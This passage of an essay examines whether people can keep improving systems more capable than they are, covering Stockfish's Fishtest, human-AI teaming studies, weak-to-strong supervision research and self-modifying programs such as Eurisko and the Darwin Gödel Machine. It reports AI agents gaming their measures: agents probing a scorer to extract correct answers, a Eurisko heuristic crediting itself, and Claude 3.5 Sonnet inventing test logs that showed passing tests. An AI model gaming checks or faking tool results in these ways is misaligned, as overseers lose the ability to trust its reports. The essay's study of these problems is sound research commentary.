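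Some of Stockfish's improvements involve even less insight. The program contains many numbers that control its search, and contributors can leave Fishtest to find better values for them. To adjust one number, Fishtest plays a version with a slightly higher value against a version with a slightly lower one, and then sets

new value = old value + c × r × (wins − losses),

where c is the size of the variation, r controls how far each result moves the number, and the wins and losses are those of the higher version. If the value is 100, c is 5 and r is 0.002, one more win than losses moves it to 100.01. Fishtest repeats this after every two games, for many thousands of games, and can adjust many numbers at once. At the end nobody may be able to explain why 87 works better than 100.

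Neural networks get their weights in much the same way. In *gradient descent*, the standard training method, a program measures the network's error on some examples and calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error. It then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The engineers only have to supply the measure of error. Evolution had no engineers, and its test was whether an animal survived and reproduced.

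Even with a good test, the source of ideas matters. Most random edits to Stockfish's code would stop it from compiling, and Hirsch had to know what null-move pruning was. If one proposal in 20 gains a point, a project needs 1,600 proposals to gain 80 points, but if only one in 20,000 does, it needs 1.6 million. Stockfish shows that people can be competent enough to propose changes to a program even when they are far worse than it at what it does.

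The tests also need more games as a program improves. The number of games is inversely proportional to the square of the gain a test has to detect, so a gain half as large takes four times as many. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* recommends looking for gains of ten points in weaker programs, whereas Stockfish looks for two, which takes about 25 times as many games. Some changes gain even less. One from December 2022, quoted in *Stockfish 15.1 is ready*, was worth 0.77 points and took 330,048 games to pass the first round. The next release was up to 50 points stronger, although the user who quoted the change had seen such constant small corrections as a sign that the program was making no progress.

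For chess, M, the highest level at which people can still usefully improve a system, is evidently many hundreds of Elo points above the best human player, and there is no sign yet of a limit. M seems to depend less on how far the program is ahead of people than on how much testing it takes to detect the next gain.

### Helping during the game

People have had much less success helping a chess program choose its moves, though at first they did add something. In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which each could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. From 2005, *freestyle* tournaments admitted any combination of people and programs. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won the first one, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill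 at getting the programs to look deeply into the right positions.

That advantage faded as the programs improved. In 2017 a program playing without human help won an online freestyle tournament. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program, nearly all games at the top level now end in draws. A person can still decide which positions to give more computer time, but this rarely changes the result.

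A person who helps improve Stockfish between games could thus still be useless during one, because overruling the program mid-game requires being right about that particular move without being able to try it 89,472 times first. A bad idea submitted to Fishtest only wastes some computer time.

Similar results have come from other fields. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people, AI systems and the two together did at the same task. It expressed each of the 370 comparisons from these experiments as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation.

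On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One experiment in the collection shows both effects with the same kind of AI system and the same type of participants. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. For every hundred reviews, the participants introduced four more errors into the AI's answers than they corrected. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%, so the participants corrected 17 more errors per hundred than they introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are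 better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain both results.

However, in more than 95% of the systems behind the negative average, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. The average effect was slightly positive for tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images (*g* = 0.19), but this could easily be due to chance. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper about people overseeing AI, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect.

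*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same studies to see whether participants ever found out which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition with this feedback. With feedback, humans and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it they did worse (−0.17), although neither figure differs reliably from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

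None of the studies deliberately varied the feedback, so something else about them may explain the difference. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if people need a test to be useful. An explanation can help someone who has learned when the AI tends to be wrong, but it may only make a wrong answer more convincing to someone who hasn't.

Newer AI systems have not reversed the overall result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find, read and analyse experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The combination did better in experiments that divided the work between the person and the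 AI, but these experiments may have differed in other ways too.

All of this supports a version of the commenter's premise, that once an AI is better than people at a task, asking people to correct its individual decisions will often make the results worse. But the experiments tested whether people could help with a task, and almost none of them tested whether people could improve the AI system itself. Stockfish is evidence that people can still improve a system long after they have stopped being able to help it with its task.

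### When the program is better at designing programs

Stockfish plays chess far better than its contributors, but it can't write C++, so they are better at improving it. The commenter is imagining an AGI that is also better than people at improving the program, and chess has no equivalent.

With a good enough test, people could in principle still contribute. A useful change could pass Fishtest whether a beginner or a genius proposed it. But testing capacity is limited, and the guide for Stockfish's contributors already includes a request not to run too many tests at once. Suppose that one human proposal in 100 is good, compared with one in 10 from the AGI, and that a laboratory can run 1,000 tests. It will find 10 improvements if it tests only human ideas and 100 if it tests only the AGI's. People can still improve the system, but the laboratory makes less progress when it uses tests on their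 ideas instead of the AGI's. The commenter's premise would then hold in its weaker sense, the one about cost.

Tests of AI designs are also much slower than games of chess. A first-round game takes about 30 seconds of one core's time, while training a large model can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. If each trial took a day, 89,472 trials in a row would take 245 years. Researchers run many small trials at once and extrapolate, but a design that works well in a small model may not work well in a large one. Fishtest has a mild form of this problem, so it retests changes that succeed in ten-second games at sixty seconds.

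A more fundamental difference is that no single score measures everything developers would want from an AGI. Chess developers want their program to win games, and anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate. With an AGI, developers would want good medical advice, sound research, honesty and much else. Every available test would measure only part of that, so changes could keep raising the score while making the system worse. AI *designers* are even harder to score. A design is only as good as the AI system it produces, so anyone grading the designer must first be able to grade the system.

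Even Stockfish's developers disagree about questions the score doesn't settle. The contributors' guide warns that making code clearer is partly a matter of taste, and asks people whose work the maintainers reject not to argue about it endlessly. The project sometimes gives up a little measured strength for simplicity. In Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260208-1422* (2026), a simpler formula passed the first round of a more lenient test after 517,472 games, although it lost 304 more games than it won. Fishtest could show that the loss of strength was at most tiny, but people had to decide that cleaner code was worth it.

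Some parts of AI development have a score close to Fishtest's. Developers can measure how quickly a program runs and how well a model predicts text it wasn't trained on. In these areas, people might keep improving a system well beyond their own level, as they have in chess. It is much harder to design a test that is easy to run for whether a research plan is promising, or whether a system would behave well in a situation nobody has foreseen.

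*AutoAnalysis* is a small example of the problem. Its AI agents screened 15,495 records, far more than the researchers could have read. To check the work, the researchers reviewed a sample of 30 papers at each stage and had a second AI model from a different family review more. The two models largely agreed, but Vaccaro and colleagues admit that this doesn't show either is accurate, because different models can make the same mistakes. They want larger independent audits, which are still feasible when the task is to copy the right numbers out of a paper, since a careful person can look them up.

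## Weaker supervisors training stronger models

Stockfish's contributors can improve a program that beats all of them because they can use Fishtest to see which changes work. People have no such test for much of what an AGI would do, so they would have to rely on their own judgement, which may be worse than the system's. Researchers have studied whether a stronger system can learn from a weaker supervisor, mostly by using a small AI model in place of human supervisors.

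### The experiment and its measure

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues began this line of work at OpenAI with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

For each task, the researchers first trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers. The supervisor then labelled new examples and got some of them wrong. Next, they trained a large model, the student, on those labels without indicating which were wrong. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers to find out how well it could do, and called that performance its ceiling.

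The *performance gap recovered* measures how far the student gets from the supervisor's level towards its own ceiling:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time, and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 15 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 75% of the gap. A student that only matches its supervisor scores zero, and one that does worse scores below zero.

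The most accurate student doesn't always recover the largest share of the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and its own ceiling. In one test, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that was right 56.6% of the time, to supervise two newer networks. One reached 60.7% with a ceiling of 63.7%, so it recovered 58% of the gap. The other reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so it recovered only 42%.

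### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

The language tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about ethics, common sense, science and other subjects. When a model about as good as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half of the gap. Larger students recovered more of the gap than smaller ones.

In chess, the models had to find the best move in a puzzle. Students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was only a little smaller, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors, and larger students recovered less. Results improved when the supervisor trained a slightly larger model, which then trained a larger one, and so on.

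*Reward modelling* means predicting which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. Developers use these predictions to train chatbots, so this task is the closest of the three to real human supervision. It also had the worst results. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human preferences will probably work poorly for superhuman systems unless researchers find better methods.

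The measure also doesn't account for how good the student was before training. Suppose a model solves 50% of the puzzles before training, its supervisor solves 20%, and its ceiling is 70%. If the model solves 40% after training, it has recovered 40% of the gap between its supervisor and its ceiling, but its score has fallen by ten points. In the chess experiments, some students with much weaker supervisors did end up worse than the same model without any puzzle training.

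### Why a student can outdo its supervisor

Random mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 similar examples and is wrong at random 40% of the time. About 600 labels will be right, so a student that gives every example the majority label gets all 1,000 right. But the student has to group the examples by something relevant, such as whether a film review is favourable, rather than by its length. A large language model has already learned many useful distinctions in *pretraining*, its initial training on an enormous amount of text.

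Burns and colleagues found signs of this inside the student. A simple classifier, fitted to the student's internal activity using correct answers, was right 72% of the time. When they first trained the student on the supervisor's flawed labels, the same kind of classifier was right 78% of the time, so the flawed labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the student. A model trained fully on correct answers was right 82% of the time.

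Their best method for language tasks makes this explicit by training the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's label and its own current answer:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's answer

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own answer, rose to 0.75 during training, so they learned mostly from themselves. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, and the student leans towards true, which counts as 1. The target is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. The method worked best with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, where it raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

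Moses Charikar and colleagues gave a mathematical explanation in 2024. Imagine every rule the student could learn as a point in a region without dents or holes. The true rule lies inside the region and the supervisor's rule lies outside. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the supervisor. From there, the directions to the supervisor and to the truth are at least a right angle apart. If we measure error as squared distance, Pythagoras's theorem then implies that the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between the two. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the more general form:

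student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (disagreement − ε),

where ε covers departures from the simple case. If the supervisor's error is 0.10, the disagreement is 0.04 and ε is zero, the student's error is at most 0.06. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has no disagreement and gains nothing. The argument usually assumes, though, that the true rule is one the student can represent.

The supervisor can also contribute knowledge of its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student that is right 60% of the time can learn from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time and reach 75%. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the gain depended on the two having complementary knowledge. The supervisor is called "weaker" because it is smaller and less capable in general, but it can start out ahead on the task itself because the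 researchers have trained it on correct answers. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for a simple model that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its supervisor and get the hard ones from its own pretraining.

### When it copies the mistakes instead

A student with unlimited examples and no other guidance would eventually match its supervisor's labels exactly, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues saw this begin in reward modelling, where a student much stronger than its supervisor often improved at first and then got worse before it had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap, but finding that point requires the correct answers.

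Later theoretical work supports this. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, show that with plenty of data a student can correct the labels early in training, then lose some of the gain by overtraining. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives the conditions under which a student does better or worse than its supervisor, and finds that an intermediate number of labels can be best. It also points to experiments on language models in which too many labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger than its supervisor.

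Surprisingly, Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. They warn that this may not hold when people supervise AI. The student models had no special practice at imitating small models, whereas future systems will have read a vast amount of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes.

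A supervisor's mistakes are most dangerous when they follow a pattern, because the student can learn the pattern. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and then had it label distorted ones for a student. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds of distortion. They compare the supervisor to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. Their remedy is to use several supervisors, start with the examples on which all of them agree, and then adjust each supervisor's weight during training. The most accurate supervisor usually received the most weight, even though the training included no answers known to be correct.

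A supervisor and a student can also share weaknesses. *CritICL* (2026) compared the mistakes of two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights. Seven of the ten most common kinds of failure were the same. A student is unlikely to correct a mistake it would have made itself, so models from one family may be poor stand-ins for human supervisors, whose mistakes could be quite different from an AI's.

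### Attempts to find better methods

The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with open models, using one with half a billion weights to supervise one with eight billion. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 sets of questions where there was room to improve. But most attempts to increase the gain failed, including retraining on the student's own corrected labels and dropping examples that looked mislabelled. Training the student partly on its own answers did better on 16 of the 21 sets, though that could be chance. EleutherAI suggested that ordinary training might already draw out nearly all of the larger model's knowledge about these tasks.

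That may have been too pessimistic, at least for other models and tasks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor had half a billion weights and the student four billion, and the task was again to predict which chatbot answer people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

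One of their methods, which recovered 78%, first asks the untrained student for its opinion on each pair of answers, in several wordings and in both orders. It then estimates how reliable the supervisor is on different kinds of examples, and combines the two opinions with Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives answer B a 90% chance of being the preferred one, and a supervisor that is right 60% of the time chooses A. The probability of B is then

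(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 86%.

The method keeps the student's opinion in this case. If the student had given B only a 60% chance, the two opinions would have cancelled out exactly.

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap in judging solutions to mathematics problems and 47% in judging code. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at judging code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the student's own untrained answers, which were much weaker for code. They also tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, and gained half a point, which could easily be noise. They attribute this result to the model's initial preferences, which were too weak to correct the labels. However, they had asked only for one-letter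 answers, and they suspect that a better way of asking would help.

The agents also cheated. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score calculated from the correct answers. By changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose, they worked out the correct answers to the questions they were least sure about. The researchers disqualified these entries, which they could detect partly because they had the correct answers throughout the search. People supervising an AI on questions beyond them would not have the answers, so they could not calculate the gap recovered or use it to choose between methods. EleutherAI likewise concludes that even if a model generalises as people hope, they need something more reliable than their unaided judgement to confirm it.

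### Drawing out ability and adding it

Drawing out an ability means getting a model to use what it has already learned. Adding an ability means enabling the model to do something that no prompt or brief training would have got it to do before. The argument from imperfect software is about adding abilities. An AGI that already used everything it had learned could improve only by gaining new abilities, and the commenter claims that people could not usefully provide them.

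The experiments mostly measure the first. A student that recovers 100% of the gap has only reached the level it would have reached with correct answers and the same amount of training. To show that a weak supervisor had added ability, an experiment would have to show that the ceiling had risen.

Burns and colleagues say they want to elicit what the strong model already knows rather than teach it new capabilities. Some of their other results suggest that training taught the models little. On many language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as they did after training on the whole set of correct answers. In chess, training on easy puzzles with correct solutions taught models what to do with a puzzle, but not how to solve difficult ones. The models got better on average, but on puzzles rated above 2,000 they did no better than untrained models,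 and sometimes slightly worse.

The two can be hard to separate, however. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses a student whose pretraining has narrowed down where the relevant feature lies, without identifying it. The supervisor's labels then lead the student to the feature itself. If the student has narrowed 10,000 dimensions down to 100, it needs on the order of 100^1.5 = 1,000 examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A learner without this pretraining would need at least about 10,000. So pretraining does most of the narrowing, but the student still learns something new from the labels. The proof guarantees this only up to the supervisor's own accuracy.

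Pretraining isn't always necessary, either. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study simple networks with random inner weights, where the student differs from its supervisor only in being wider. For certain tasks, the student's error is proportional to the square of the supervisor's, so cutting the supervisor's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. The student then reaches an accuracy that neither network had before, though it had no prior knowledge of the task for the supervisor to draw out. In other cases, the student doesn't improve on its supervisor.

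But this works by filtering out errors, and filtering can't supply something the supervisor leaves out completely. In *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), another theoretical study, the student removes much of the supervisor's random noise, but whatever the supervisor cannot represent at all still limits how well the student can do. Training to match such a supervisor even makes the student discard things it could have learned.

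*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) comes closer to adding ability. It warns that copying weaker models directly makes a strong student worse. Instead, it compares two weaker models, one better than the other at some skill, and trains the student to move in the direction from the worse one to the better one. The student can therefore gain more of the skill without falling to their general level. One of the weaker models must already have the skill, so the method can pass on an ability but not create one that no supervisor has.

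In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), the students learned multi-step tasks from a weaker model's attempts, including the failed ones. A search program arranged these attempts as a tree and combined the best parts. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, one student did better than a model trained on expert examples, which was supposed to be the upper limit. The extra ability probably came from the search, which could pick out the steps that worked. This resembles improvement by testing more than learning from a weaker model's judgement.

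Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, people made models more capable mainly by training larger networks on more text. In pretraining, a model is scored on how well it predicts the next piece of text, so nobody has to grade its answers.

### How large a gap researchers have tested

The 2023 experiment still has the widest gap between supervisor and student, a factor of about ten million in training computation. Most later work used open models with much smaller gaps. EleutherAI's student had 16 times as many weights as its supervisor. EleutherAI's rule of thumb is that training computation grows with the square of a model's size, which makes the gap in computation a factor of about 256. Jeon and colleagues went up to a factor of 140 in size, from half a billion to 70 billion weights, or roughly 20,000 in computation.

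Supervision often works better when the gap between supervisor and student is small. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), models with seven billion weights gained more from a supervisor of their own size than from one about a fifth as large. This makes the step-by-step approach from the chess experiments attractive. People could train a slightly smarter system, which would train the next one. However, Burns and colleagues saw only small improvements from this approach on language tasks and none in reward modelling. Even if it worked, people would directly supervise only the first system, and AI systems would supervise the rest, much as the commenter expects.

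Using ten million times as much computation also doesn't make the student ten million times as intelligent. GPT-4 was far from superhuman at most of these tasks, and people had supplied or could check the correct answers. Much of what the students needed to know was probably in their pretraining text, because people had written about it. A system well beyond human level would have learned some things that no person ever wrote down, and Burns and colleagues expect such knowledge to be harder to draw out. Their AlexNet experiment is somewhat reassuring, because the newer networks saw no labelled images in pretraining and still beat their supervisor. As a further check, Burns and colleagues suggested having third-graders supervise the strongest models.

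## Programs that rewrite their own code, from Eurisko to the Darwin Gödel Machine

The argument from imperfect software concludes that an AGI will have to modify itself many times. For about half a century, researchers have been building programs that modify themselves. None of these programs is an AGI, but their history shows how much self-modification has achieved so far, why it tends to stop, and how much people still contribute.

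### Eurisko

In the mid-1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored mathematics. It started with simple concepts such as sets and lists, plus a large collection of *heuristics*, rules of thumb for choosing what to investigate and judging whether a result was interesting. It created new concepts by altering old ones. For example, two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first items are equal and the rest of the lists are equal. AM dropped the condition about the first items, which left a test for whether two lists have the same length. This led it to numbers, and later to prime numbers.

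After a while AM stopped finding anything interesting. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, say this happened because it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Its heuristics for exploring sets were not much help in number theory. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, therefore treated heuristics as one more subject to explore, and could alter its own much as AM had altered definitions.

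Improving a program by changing its rules works only if a small change to a rule usually produces another sensible rule. A small random change to a long piece of program code usually breaks it. Eurisko instead stored each concept as a box with labelled slots, as the journalist George Johnson explained in the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*. The box for an energy gun in a war game had one slot that listed its weapon types and another that pointed to its firing range. Eurisko's rules, called heuristics, had slots too, so it could change one condition of a rule and leave the rest alone.

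In the war game Traveller, players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. Lenat won a national tournament in 1981 with a fleet that Eurisko had helped design, made up mostly of small, slow, heavily armoured ships. The organisers changed the rules, and he won again in 1982. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, because he had regularly gone through its results and removed the bad ideas. Eurisko was also applied to electronics. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, reports that three experiments produced some novel designs and design rules.

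Designing a better fleet isn't self-improvement, though, and Eurisko's changes to its own rules were less impressive. Eurisko rated each heuristic partly by the discoveries it had contributed to. One of the first heuristics Eurisko created rose almost to the top of the scale. Lenat found that it only searched for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of contributors. In response, he put a small part of the program where Eurisko could not modify it.

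Lenat supplied the first heuristics, the rules of each game, the protected code and much of the judgement. Eurisko also eventually ran out of useful changes. Lenat decided that such programs needed far more general knowledge, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand.

### The bootstrap fallacy

According to Hall, experiences like these led many AI researchers to dismiss unlimited self-improvement by machines as the "bootstrap fallacy". They mentioned AM and Eurisko most often, which he finds ironic because those two programs had come closest to the kind of learning everyone wanted. Hall also wrote in 2007 that research on programs that write programs had largely disappeared, and that genetic programming, the main kind that remained, had the same limit as Eurisko.

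The theoretical argument for the dictum is about *inductive bias*, the assumptions a learner makes before it sees any data. Stronger assumptions make a learner faster, but they restrict what it can learn and make it more likely to get stuck. A learner with weak assumptions is more general, but too slow for problems of any significant size. On this view, any learning system fast enough to be useful must be limited.

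Hall disagrees, and one of his reasons is that evolution also searches for structures that work, and every structure it builds increases the number of possible changes. By the logic of the bootstrap fallacy, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. It did not, so there must be some way to keep such a search manageable. This is a good objection to the claim that unlimited self-improvement is impossible, but it is not much help in building a self-improving system, because nobody knows exactly how evolution managed it, and evolution had billions of years of real-world tests.

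### A compiler that compiles itself

In a 2021 essay for *The New Yorker*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave a simpler example of self-improvement that stops. Suppose a programmer writes the source code for a compiler that produces fast programs, but the only compiler available produces slow ones. The programmer uses the existing compiler to turn the source code into a working compiler, A. Because A is a slow program, it might take an hour to compile something large, but the program it produces is fast.

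The programmer now uses A to compile A's own source code. The result, B, does the same job as A in perhaps ten minutes, so the compiler has improved itself. But if B compiles the same source code, the result is another copy of B, because A and B follow the same instructions and so produce the same output from the same input. The developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, use this as a test. They have GCC compile itself repeatedly, and if the last two copies differ, they know something is wrong.

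Yampolskiy's optimising program gains 20%, then 3%, then nothing. It takes a little longer to stop than Chiang's because it rewrites its source code, so each pass has new text to work on. Both programs get faster without acquiring any new method of making programs faster. Further gains require somebody to invent a new method and add it to the source code. Human compiler writers do this regularly, and an AGI presumably could too. Chiang's example therefore shows that an AGI would need new ideas to keep improving, but not that it would stop after one round.

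### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. One part of the program works on whatever task it has. Another part searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what is known about its environment, and the measure of success it should maximise. It makes a change as soon as it can prove that

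expected success if it makes the change now > expected success if it keeps searching.

The right-hand side of the inequality includes any better changes that the search might still find. If a change would bring a 10% gain but rule out a 50% gain that the machine can expect to find an hour later, the inequality fails and the machine keeps searching. The same test applies to changes to the proof searcher, so the machine needs no separate procedure for improving the way it improves.

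In theory, this completely solves Eurisko's problem, since a heuristic that merely takes credit for other heuristics' discoveries does not provably increase success. But nobody has built a practical Gödel machine. Like Hutter's nearly optimal program, it has to search through proofs, and the number of possible proofs doubles with every additional bit of length. The facts it would need are also hard to express as axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that lets an AI programmer run tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how developers trained the underlying model, and it may only confuse a model used to a different one, so researchers have to try it to find out.

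People would still set the axioms and the original measure of success. The machine could change anything else its proofs allowed, although proofs about a successor that also relies on proofs raise further difficulties.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Language models gave researchers a new source of ideas for code changes. An early system, STOP, was a short program that prompted a language model to improve other programs, kept the versions that scored best, and was then given its own code to improve. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on self-modifying agents, reports that average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. This fits John von Neumann's conjecture that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves.

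The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues developed at the University of British Columbia and the Tokyo company Sakana AI, replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. It works on *coding agents*, each consisting of a language model and its scaffold. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them completely.

Each round begins with the choice of a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

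1/(1 + exp(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + children),

where the score is the fraction of programming tasks it solved, and only children that can still edit code count. An agent that solved 50% of the tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solved 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so it is almost three times as likely to become a parent. The formula favours good agents, but also ones that have not yet had much chance to produce something better.

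Another model, OpenAI's o1, then reads a record of the parent failing at a task and suggests one general improvement, written as a feature request. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, and the result is a new agent.

The new agent first attempts ten tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On the main benchmark, the most promising agents go on to attempt 200 in total. An agent stays in the archive as long as it runs and can edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Its score affects only how often it becomes a parent itself.

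Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks: SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from open-source software projects, and Polyglot, which consists of exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, it had risen from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. We would expect a lower score on the full benchmark, because an agent chosen as the best of many on a small sample is usually a bit lucky.

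A competent programmer would also have thought of most of the changes. The agents gained a tool that replaces a piece of text in a file only if that text appears once. They also began to make several attempts at a problem, use a model to pick the best, and record what had already failed.

### Did the agents get better at improving themselves?

The researchers repeated the experiment with parts of the method switched off.

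| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row matters most for *recursive* self-improvement. There, the original agent did all the editing and never got better at it, but the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. The full version gained 30, so the agents' growing skill at modifying agents accounts for about 11. In the full version, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the third row, which is further evidence that this skill grew.

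The comparison has some weaknesses. The SWE-bench figures come from single runs, because a run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, whereas three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% and differed little. The full version also cost more than twice as much as the versions in the third and fourth rows. *Dalek* cites a 2026 study in which evolving the scaffold did not consistently beat the much simpler method of giving the model more computation on each task, on the same budget.

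Testing also limits the method. Testing an agent on 60 tasks costs about $350, and its score can easily be six points too high or too low by chance. Comparing two agents to within half a point would take about 20,000 tasks each and cost roughly $117,000 per agent, but this version of SWE-bench has only 500 tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine can therefore reliably detect only large gains, whereas Stockfish's contributors can collect hundreds of tiny ones because games of chess cost almost nothing to run.

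The agents changed only their scaffold, not the weights of the underlying language model, so the "self" that improved was mainly a set of tools and instructions. On SWE-bench, the agents used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout. On Polyglot, the same Claude model edited the agents' code, while OpenAI's o3-mini solved the tasks.

The improved scaffold also helped some other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score on SWE-bench rose from 19% to 59.5%. But when Zhang and colleagues moved the best Polyglot scaffold from o3-mini to the same Claude model, the score rose only from 35.6% to 36.8%. They take their results as evidence that the improvements are general, but the evidence is stronger for SWE-bench than for Polyglot.

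*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes such a system as a pair (W, C), where W is the frozen weights and C is the scaffold, the code around them. For any W there is plausibly a maximum performance, V*(W), that no scaffold can exceed. The rise from 20% to 50% shows that the first scaffold used less than half of what Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do on these tasks. Much of the gain may therefore come from ability the model already had, as in the experiments with weak supervisors. The paper also warns against assuming that frozen weights keep a system safely limited, because a scaffold that can write itself new tools may keep gaining abilities for a long time.

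People set nearly everything else, including the goal, the benchmarks, the models and the budget. The agents could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

### How it gamed its own measure

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed result as plain text without running anything. In one case it produced a detailed record of software tests all passing, though it had never run them. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that this false record then became part of the text the model was working from, so the model continued as if its changes had passed the tests.

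Zhang and colleagues tried to get the Darwin Gödel Machine to solve this problem. They had the scaffold insert special markers whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, it was imitating a tool. An agent could earn up to one point for avoiding this, and a second point if it also used tools properly every time. In a run of 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 without cheating. Its methods included code that removed invented results from the output.

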